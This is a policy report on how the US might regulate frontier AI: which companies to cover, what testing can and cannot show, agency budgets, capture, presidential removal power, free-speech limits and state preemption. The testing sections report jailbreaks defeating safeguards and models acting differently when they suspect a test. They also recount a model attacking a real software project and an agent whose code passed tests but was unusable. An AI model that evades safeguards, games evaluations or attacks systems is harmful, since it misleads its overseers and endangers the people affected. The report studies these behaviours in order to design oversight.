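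Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of models. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Officials can check spending in a company's accounts, the list of big spenders changes slowly, and start-ups stay off it. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

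Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many of the dangers do not come from any single model. A thief might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep Heron under control. A hundred small models working together might be more dangerous than one large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker. A pill stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its controls fail, so regulators watch the whole bank.

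A company could try to escape a rule for the largest spenders by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. The authors reply that banking law already treats companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious in such a small industry. They accept a second objection, that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, the rule will miss many of the people who can do harm. They admit that they have no very good answer to this and recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. A revenue threshold misses big spenders with nothing to sell yet, which is the gap King found in the FRONTIER Act.

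The most direct way to decide which models the rules cover is to measure what the models can do, as Trump's June order does for hacking. But if a dangerous finding brings a company under the rules, the company has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous traits may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which traits matter. The government could test models itself, but it would first need another rule to get access to them.

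The table applies the three triggers to invented cases.

| Case | 10^26 training operations | $1 billion in company spending | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it |
| A small Larkfield model that is expert at hacking | Misses it | Covers it | Covers it if somebody tests it |
| A start-up's $20 million adaptation of an open-weight model to design viruses | Probably misses it | Misses it | Covers it if somebody tests it |
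| A retailer's large but harmless shopping assistant in 2030 | Covers it needlessly | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover developers that have both begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. That order is sensible because spending and computing power are good enough to decide which companies must admit examiners, who can then find out what the models do. The start-up with the virus model would still not be covered, so an agency would need a separate rule for specialized biological models.

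### What a test can show

Suppose testers ask Heron to break into a copy of a hospital's network. If it succeeds once, they know it can. If it fails 100 times in a row, they know much less. A model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt would still fail every time with a probability of

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The testers therefore can't confidently rule out a success rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 300 times.

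The calculation also assumes that the testers drew out Heron's best performance. IFP, a think tank that wants more funding for CAISI, says this takes a lot of labor. Testers have to try different setups because a model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software and tools around it. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. Someone may still find a better setup a month after the agency finishes.

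Tests of safeguards have the same limit. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the earlier model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one. This is progress, but the institute had found such a weakness in every system it had tested, so a more patient attacker may still get around safeguards that withstand a week of attempts.

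Comparisons between models are more reliable than judgments of a single model, because any weakness in the test affects all the models compared to some extent. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The British institute, AISI, has since worked with CAISI on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it is worse at hacking than the leading American models. Results like these help a hospital choose between products, but they don't establish that the better model is safe enough.

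Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Once Heron and its successor both solve nearly every problem, their scores no longer show how far apart they are. The British institute reported in 2025 that models completed its apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In its cost estimates, IFP assumes that a government could use a set of evaluations for many years without a major update. At the pace the institute measured, that looks optimistic for hacking, and testing may cost more than IFP estimates.

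A high score may also overstate what a model can do. In August 2025 METR, the independent evaluator, gave an AI agent 18 programming tasks from real software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was good enough for the projects to use without changes. Newer models are far better programmers, but computers can still grade some parts of a job much more easily than others.

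Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, points out that there is no agreed way to measure two of the four main risks in OpenAI's June blueprint, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. She finds that even the methods for evaluating cyber and biological risks are unsettled. The blueprint would have CAISI develop the missing methods later, together with the companies it measures.

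A model may also recognize when it is being tested. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

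The British institute ran into this problem when it investigated its own July 2026 accident, in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. Researchers replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but more often wrote that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone does not show whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognizing tests. The original model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, so a belief that the victim was fictional does not fully explain the attacks. An agency with continuing access could compare test results with records of ordinary use, which would be better evidence than more tests.

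### False alarms and second opinions

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 10 are dangerous and the test flags 8 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 safe models. The share of flagged models that are dangerous is

8 ÷ (8 + 99) ≈ 7.5%.

More than nine in ten alarms are false, even though the test sounds fairly accurate, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. An agency that permanently blocked every flagged model would soon lose its credibility, and two dangerous models would still pass the test.

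Acting on a flag that is probably wrong may still be worthwhile if the response is mild. In an earlier example, a 30-day delay to Heron cost $3 billion and the feared disaster $1 trillion. Suppose only one dangerous model in ten would cause the disaster, and the delay always led to a fix. If a flag has a 7.5% chance of being right, delaying the flagged model would prevent an expected loss of 0.075 × 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $7.5 billion, which is more than the delay costs. Such a flag can justify a delay to examine the model, though it would be a poor reason for a ban.

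If the agency gives the 107 flagged models a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to the first's, about 6.4 dangerous models and 9.9 safe ones will fail again. Of the models that fail both tests, 39% are dangerous. But blocking only the models that fail both would let through 3.6 of the 10 dangerous models, up from 2 with one test. If both tests use similar questions, their errors will tend to overlap and the second will add little. A trial with human volunteers would therefore be a better check on a written biology exam than another exam.

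The results also depend on how common dangerous models are. If 20% of models were dangerous, the original test would flag 160 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, so two-thirds of the flagged models would be dangerous. A test that seems useless today could become valuable if more models become dangerous as they grow more powerful. Nobody knows whether 1% or 20% of models are dangerous.

A safety case adds an explanation of why the results support the conclusion, which neither test provides. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues, some of them at the British institute, published a template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways someone might cause harm, chooses tasks that stand in for each one, and reports how the model did. If Larkfield tested Heron only on finding software flaws, a reviewer could ask whether Heron could also help trick employees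 into giving up their passwords. The safety case makes such omissions easier to see, but the reviewer still has to know enough to notice them.

### Money, staff and pay

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, according to IFP. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. DSIT (2025), the British science and technology ministry, plans to give the British institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2030. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News puts it at eight times. The estimates seem to differ mostly over whether to count the loan.

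The British figure is also flat for four years, so inflation will reduce it while the models become harder to test.

Britain's AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI does not publish a headcount, but Transformer reports that AISI has over three times as many employees. CAISI's staff are widely respected, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that remain secret, so this is only weak evidence that it tests less well.

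The gap in pay is the hardest to close. IFP bases its estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. Technical staff at the British institute mostly earn between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $190,000). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee. At that rate, CAISI's yearly budget would cover stock awards for ten people.

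IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, to carry out everything the administration has assigned to it. The larger budget includes only about $6 million for computing power. If each attempt on the hospital network cost $5,000 in computing, a test of 100 attempts would cost $500,000, and $6 million would pay for 12 such tests a year. Falling computing prices would help, but longer tasks would use up some of the savings.

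Some officials in Washington agree that CAISI needs more resources. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop (2026) reported. Representative Jay Obernolte has said it needs close to the $100 million a year in his June draft, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, but it prepared that request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. A House bill would authorize $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling allowed.

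### Ways to keep up

Special hiring rules are the usual remedy for low pay. IFP notes that NIST can already pay senior scientists above the normal limit and temporarily borrow staff from other agencies. ARI suggests that evaluators could work under a national laboratory's more flexible pay rules. IFP also supports a bill to create a nonprofit foundation that could collect private money for fellowships at NIST. The British institute pays a technical allowance that makes up a third or more of many salaries. It has attracted skilled people with pay that CAISI could match, though salaries are generally lower in Britain, so the same pay would be somewhat less competitive in the United States.

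None of this helps an office that isn't hiring. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, last updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams, including cyber, biology and frontier models, and marks each one as not currently hiring.

Shared tests would save each agency from building its own. In July, NIST announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Secret questions are useful because a model cannot have memorized the answers in training. But the first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*), so it will measure performance more than danger.

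DualChem, which the data company Scale AI published in October, comes closer. It is the first benchmark from a partnership between a company and CAISI, and should help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. Separate funding for standards and tests would reduce such conflicts of interest. The British institute has released a free tool that ends a test once the result is precise enough and uses the saved computing on uncertain questions, which could let an agency do considerably more testing on a small budget.

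Governments could also use AI to do more testing. A model could write new problems when old ones are no longer useful, try thousands of setups, and read more transcripts than any human team could. An agency should probably not rely on Heron to grade itself, or on a closely related model that might share its blind spots. It could check an AI reviewer by mixing in transcripts of known misbehavior and counting how many the reviewer finds. But government offices tend to buy software slowly and run it on old systems, and some of the evidence would be classified. An agency that waited for a crisis before adopting these tools would have little time to learn when they fail.

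Better tools may not be enough if developers keep changing their models. Suppose a team of 12 needs four weeks to test a model properly and works 48 weeks a year. If six companies each release six models a year, the agency needs three teams, or 36 people. If it also ran the same test on 50 smaller updates a year from each company, it would need 25 more teams, or 300 more people. CAISI could plausibly grow to 36 people within a year or two, but not easily to 336.

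This is a strong practical reason to certify a developer's processes as well as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in anything they are training or using, and report major decisions in between. Nobody would then have to argue about whether an update counts as a new model. ARI adds examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at large banks, who would check whether Larkfield follows its own safety plan and whether the plan is good enough. Tests could reveal that Heron had crossed a danger line and Larkfield had done nothing, but examiners could also discover that Larkfield had never run the test.

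A careful company can still build a dangerous model, so the most powerful models need to be tested even when the company's process is good. ARI expects that the government may eventually need private examiners to handle the workload, but proposes that it keep doing some of the examinations itself in every area of risk. This would be expensive, but Boeing's regulators showed what can happen when officials rely on a company's account of its product. An agency that stopped testing models itself would also gradually lose the ability to tell a good examination from a bad one.

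## Whether an agency could be kept independent and within the law

An agency with excellent tests could still misuse the results. The power to stop Larkfield, the imaginary developer, from releasing a dangerous model would be valuable to Larkfield, to its rivals and to the president. For most of a century, Congress often gave such powers to commissions whose members the president could not fire over a disagreement. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out that protection for most agencies, so the designers of an AI agency need other protections that fit within the constitutional limits on licensing.

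### How an industry captures its regulator

Companies rarely need bribes to capture an agency. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for advice, and many of those experts work for the companies. Suppose an agency needs to decide what score on a hacking test marks a model as dangerous. Larkfield's engineers suggest 60%. They may honestly believe in that threshold, but they also know that their own model, Heron, scores 55% and would fall below it.

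Companies can also gain influence through the prospect of jobs. An examiner who hopes to work for Larkfield at several times a government salary has a reason not to make enemies there. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, has counted 98 senior officials from the Biden administration who went on to AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It concedes that the Trump administration may have pushed some of them out of government. The count shows how common such moves are, but it doesn't show that anyone went easy on a future employer. Barring examiners from such jobs for two years after they leave the agency would reduce the temptation but make them harder to recruit.

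Rules can also protect large companies from small ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year and Larkfield earns $50 million a day from Heron, Larkfield earns enough to cover it in under ten hours. A start-up with $40 million in yearly revenue would spend half of it on compliance. Ball opposes a central AI regulator but thinks large technology companies have rarely lobbied for such protection in recent decades.

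Research on AI policy suggests that weak rules are the more likely danger. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mostly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals and neglected others. Fifteen said companies influence which issues get attention, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews record what experts believe and do not measure how much policy changed, but they suggest that exempting start-ups, the usual remedy for capture, would solve only part of the problem.

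Companies are spending more on influence. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026)). Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)). Its six-month total is about a quarter of the yearly budget of CAISI, the government's AI testing center.

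Much of the pressure comes from outside the AI industry. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that software and services companies employed 30% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025. Others worked for industries such as health care, media and finance. Ball warns that professions threatened by AI might press a central regulator to hold AI back, so capture could also make an agency too strict. A lawyers' association might argue that legal advice from Heron is a safety risk. An agency responsible only for a few catastrophic dangers could do less for such groups.

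### What a president could do with an approval power

A president's appointee could approve one company's model in a week and keep asking another company for more tests. The second company would struggle to prove it was being punished, because a cautious regulator would ask for more tests too. Officials could also demand something unrelated to safety in return for approval, such as shares in the company or better terms on a military contract. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June, outsiders could not tell whether it was acting out of caution or retaliation.

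Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the Trump administration governs by controlling access to things companies need, which lets it reward allies and punish opponents. Large companies confident of their influence may gain more from this discretion than from a comprehensive statute. Within a day of Trump's June order on frontier models, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies to position themselves to become "trusted partners" with early access to new models.

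Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, points out that a government that is harsh to Anthropic today could favor it tomorrow. He says this could lead to what the economist Luigi Zingales calls a "Medici vicious circle," in which companies use market power to gain political power, then use political power to gain more market power. In such a circle, industry capture and political misuse are part of the same exchange of favors between companies and officials.

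An agency that approves models could also use that power to influence what they say. An official might write a standard against "bias" or "misinformation" and test models against it with questions about the president. China's registration tests already begin with political content. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality. His order applies only to government purchases, but a licensing agency could impose a similar standard on every model sold. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have required the Commerce Department to study how federal agencies' dealings with AI platforms about model outputs might affect free speech, Roll Call reported. Such a study might reveal government pressure to change outputs, but only after it had occurred. Limiting the agency's tests to a short list of dangers, as the four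 senators' 2024 framework would have done, would make that pressure harder to apply.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and antitrust. By law, he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He did not accuse them of any of these, and told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

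Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president. He concluded that anyone who exercises that power on the president's behalf must answer to the president and be removable at will, which lets voters know whom to blame. He added that officials insulated from the president tend to become more dependent on Congress, so they are not free of politics. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention a general removal power and that independent agencies date back to 1887. She also argued that Congress might not have given these agencies so much authority if it had known the president would control them.

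The Court found that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them. An AI licensing agency would probably do all three. If Congress created a five-member AI commission with the old protection against removal, the president could still fire the members from the other party and leave their seats empty. Including the protection might also endanger the rest of the law. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether agencies' powers should survive once their leaders lose their independence, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026). However, the Court has usually struck down only the protection and left the agency's powers in place.

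The ruling leaves a few openings. The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately, saying it may follow the tradition of the first national banks. In a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept a Fed governor in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the decision upheld the governors' protection, while Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let the governor answer the charges against her. The distinction matters little for an AI agency, which could hardly claim to follow the tradition of the first national banks.

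Congress has a more useful opening with bodies that only investigate and inform, because the Court distinguished their work from the power to take companies to court. The National Law Review describes this opening as narrow. Congress could try to use it for an office that tested models and reported to Congress but could not license, fine or give orders. It could also put the testers under the Government Accountability Office, whose head only Congress can remove. Someone who answers to the president would still have to act on the results.

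Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs), argues for a similar division of work in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*. He would leave political decisions to politicians and have CAISI and competing private examiners measure what models can do. Wilf-Townsend is more cautious. He thinks private examiners could provide a partial buffer, especially if they had long contracts that the government could end only through a formal process, but he warns that a badly designed private system could be worse than a good public agency.

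But the official who licenses the examiners would serve at the president's pleasure, and could find a reason to revoke the license of any examiner that embarrassed the White House. The administration could also ignore the examiners' findings. Those findings would be most useful if the law required the examiners to publish them, because a president who blocked Heron after a good report, or cleared it after a very bad one, would then face pressure to explain the decision.

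### The design choices that remain

Congress can still use procedure to limit a president's control. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must act. For example, a law could require four of five commissioners to approve an order. If the president's party held three seats, it would need a vote from the other side. If the president fired the two opposition members, the commission could not approve any orders until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

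The effect of such a deadlock depends on whether models need the agency's approval before release. Under a licensing law they would, so no new model could reach the market, and companies would press the president to fill the seats. If the agency could only order shutdowns, every model would stay on the market, and a president who wanted no regulation could get it by firing two people. A four-vote rule is therefore a poor choice for emergency powers, though it might suit a decision to refuse a license permanently.

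The main choices all have costs.

| Design choice | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A commission instead of a single head | Members of both parties see the evidence and can object in public | Slower, and the president can fire them |
| Fixed terms | Experience can outlast an election | No longer a shield against firing |
| Funding from industry fees | The budget does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress | It depends on the companies instead |
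| Published criteria | Outsiders can compare how officials treated two companies | Companies may train models to pass, so some questions must stay secret |
| Deadlines for decisions | Officials cannot stall forever | Officials may rush, or refuse a license to be safe |
| Appeal to a court | Officials must give reasons to a judge the president cannot fire | Slow, and judges may accept claims of secrecy |
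| An inspector general | Somebody inside can uncover abuse | The president can fire the inspector too |
| A sunset clause | Congress must review the agency before renewing it | Opponents can end it by blocking renewal |

Some of these protections have recently failed. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't cut off its funding, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But such funding doesn't protect an agency from a leader who wants it to do less. In 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to ask for more money.

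The sunset clause in the June draft would have ended CAISI's authority after three years. The center would have spent much of that time hiring, and examiners might have hesitated to leave good jobs for an office that could soon close. A longer term, or a clause that ended only the power to block models, would let Congress review the most dangerous power without dismissing the experts.

Published criteria and court appeals look strongest because they do not depend on the president's restraint. If Larkfield and a rival got the same test results but only the rival got a license, Larkfield could ask a judge to make the agency explain. An agency with a secret standard would not face that comparison. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a clear procedure for restricting or pausing a model and for penalties that do not depend on "political whims." A secret annex for weapons-related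 tests could be compatible with this if a judge could read it.

### Are code, weights and outputs speech?

Larkfield could also challenge the licensing law itself. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) review the objections Larkfield might raise. Both work for groups concerned about AI risk, and Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty to stop superintelligence. They want strong rules to survive in court and conclude that licensing could do so, so the obstacles they concede deserve particular attention.

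The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging freedom of speech, and computer code can count as speech. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export his encryption program. A federal appeals court protected the source code, which people write and read, but did not extend that protection to object code, which a machine runs. The decision no longer binds any court, but Mark and Scher use its reasoning. Engineers read and discuss the software that trains Heron, so it is probably speech. Nobody reads Heron's weights, which are instructions to a machine. A ban on publishing the weights would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on publishing the training method. Critics might reply that a language model's function is expression, so nobody can separate the two.

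Courts have not settled whether AI outputs are protected speech. Mark and Scher expect them to protect text that a person produces with Heron as that person's speech, without giving Heron rights of its own. The law professor Eugene Volokh emphasizes readers' rights, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. Another law professor, Peter Salib, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech at all. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as speech. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that outputs are strongly protected and to write a law that courts would still uphold.

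### When a license restrains speech

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward. Courts are especially hostile to outright bans on publication. The government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971 because it could not show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

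A ban on publishing AI research would have to pass this test. Mark and Scher doubt that a forecast of catastrophe would be enough without hard evidence. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are evidence of real harm, but none of that harm has been irreparable. Treaties that outlaw research into superintelligence would therefore be more vulnerable to legal challenge in the United States than limits on data centers, which nobody considers speech.

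Courts are more willing to accept a licensing system that affects speech if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Putting that burden on the government conflicts with the main purpose of licensing, which is to make Larkfield prove that Heron is safe. If the evidence were unclear, Larkfield could lose before the agency and then win in court. Mark and Scher recommend that the government bear the burden and also praise licensing for making developers argue for safety in advance, but they do not explain how to do both. Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring Larkfield to supply the evidence and the agency to explain why it falls short.

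The safeguards may be unnecessary if a rule is content-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on what anyone says. A test of whether Heron can break into a computer network comes close, because it concerns an action. But a test of whether Heron will write instructions for a biological weapon concerns the content of text, so the government would probably have to show that such a rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. It might succeed, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack.

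A standard on political bias or misinformation would be much harder to defend, since the Court has refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. The First Amendment therefore also helps prevent misuse of the agency. If an official ordered Larkfield to make Heron kinder to the president, Larkfield would have a good case. Larkfield would find it harder to object to a political slant that was only a side effect. Mark and Scher note that ordinary training gives models political leanings and that safety training can strengthen some of them, even when nobody intends it.

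### What the statute would have to say

Two Supreme Court decisions make it risky for an agency to rely on a vague law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, the 40-year-old practice in which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means.

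Suppose a law let the Commerce Secretary "take appropriate steps to promote AI safety," and the Secretary used it to block Heron. Larkfield would argue that Congress had said nothing about blocking models, and would probably win. Mark and Scher find that no existing agency has clear authority to restrict frontier models in general. CAISI's parent body can write standards but not enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rules, exists to secure supplies for national defense and is a weak basis for keeping software off the market.

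A very precise law, such as one with a fixed compute threshold, would soon go out of date. But if Congress covered any "dangerous model" without defining the term, judges would end up defining it. The best solution is a law that states the agency's powers exactly, such as the power to forbid training, release or publication of weights, and lets the agency revise the threshold within stated limits. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly delegate such choices.

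### Notice, hearings and equal treatment

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking away property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker. This protects a company only if it has a legitimate claim to the property, not just a hope of getting it. Larkfield's claim would be weak when it first applied for a license and much stronger once it had one. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend the license of an uninsured driver after a crash without first holding a hearing on whether he might be at fault.

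Emergencies are an exception to the rule that a hearing comes first. In 1908 the Court let Chicago seize spoiled food immediately and hear the owner's objections later. An agency could probably halt Heron before a hearing if the model were attacking hospitals. It would have a weaker case for skipping the hearing if it only feared that Heron might attack them next year.

Mark and Scher suggest licenses that expire, so that companies don't acquire a permanent claim. Expiring licenses would make the agency's decisions easier to defend but increase the danger of political misuse, because a company that needs a renewal every year has a reason to keep pleasing officials. Longer licenses that the agency could suspend in an emergency would be a reasonable compromise. Mark and Scher leave open whether the government would owe Larkfield compensation for a model it never allowed on the market.

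A company that officials single out can also claim unequal treatment. The Supreme Court let a homeowner sue a village that demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, although it asked others for only 15 feet. Such claims rarely succeed, because the government needs only a rational reason for the difference. Records of Larkfield's missed safety tests would normally be enough.

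### Whether rulemaking is too slow

Before a federal agency can change an important rule, the White House's regulatory review office can take up to 90 days to examine the draft. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can spend another 90 on the final version. That is up to

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days,

without counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow more than fourfold in that time. A new reporting form for companies needs separate approval. The steps Mark and Scher list for this add up to 208 days, before a final review of up to 60 more.

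They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from these procedures. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause," and a 2012 government survey found that they had issued about a third of rules without advance notice. But an explicit exemption from Congress would be safer than relying on this exception. In 2022, a judge struck down the federal mask mandate for travelers partly because officials had used the exception improperly.

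*Slaughter*, which came after this advice, makes procedure more valuable as a check on the president. Some of the exemptions would do more harm than others. Skipping the White House review would save up to 180 days and remove one way for a president to influence the rules. Independent agencies must now submit to that review too, and the president can fire a leader who refuses, as the National Law Review points out. Skipping public comment would save only a month or two and give outsiders less chance to object before a rule took effect.

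Comments are not a perfect defense against capture either. Jason and Susan Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that agencies changed them to suit businesses but not other commenters. Even so, a published comment from Larkfield is easier to challenge than a private meeting. An agency could put an urgent test into effect at once, take comments afterward, and let the test expire after six months unless it issued a final rule. It could also decide individual licenses without writing a new rule for each.

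### One national rule or a federal floor

Congress would also have to decide what happens to state laws. A company trains one Heron for the whole country, so a demanding rule in California affects customers in Texas who had no vote on it. Federal officials know more than state officials about weapons and foreign hackers, and they can examine a model once so that fifty states don't each have to. Supporters of preemption (overriding state laws with federal law) also want to spare companies conflicting requirements.

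The burden of a patchwork of state laws depends on whether the laws conflict. Larkfield can usually meet both California's and New York's incident-reporting deadlines by meeting New York's, which is shorter. But if one state required a safety feature that another prohibited, Larkfield would have to make two versions of Heron or leave one of the states. Licensing would be worse still, because several states might test the same model and reach different decisions. The case for a single national authority is therefore much stronger for approvals than for disclosure.

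Opponents want federal law to set minimum protections that states can exceed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the June draft would have turned existing state protections into a federal ceiling. States have acted while Congress stalled, and they can respond to harms that Congress did not foresee. *Slaughter* strengthens the opponents' case, because a president cannot fire California's attorney general. If the White House told a federal agency to leave a favored company alone, state officials could still enforce their own laws.

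ARI would allow preemption only in exchange for strong federal rules, and only for the specific task the federal government takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. Companies would not need separate approvals from fifty states for that task. States would keep their other laws, such as those on fraud and child safety, and a company that complied with the federal rules could still face lawsuits. Courts would still have to decide whether a particular state law was about catastrophic risk.

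The push for federal preemption of state AI laws began as a demand for less regulation. In 2025 Republicans attached a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws to a tax and spending bill, then removed it after objections from their own senators, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* reports that Trump signed an order to curb state regulation on December 11, 2025. A president can sue states or threaten to withhold money, but generally needs Congress to override their laws.

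During 2026, the sponsors of federal bills offered more oversight and asked the states to give up less authority. Even the June draft, which would have overridden state laws for three years, would have let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards. By December 4, none of the three major frontier AI bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. The states would therefore remain a check on a captured or politicized federal agency, but the bills no longer include the override that attracted many companies and Republicans.
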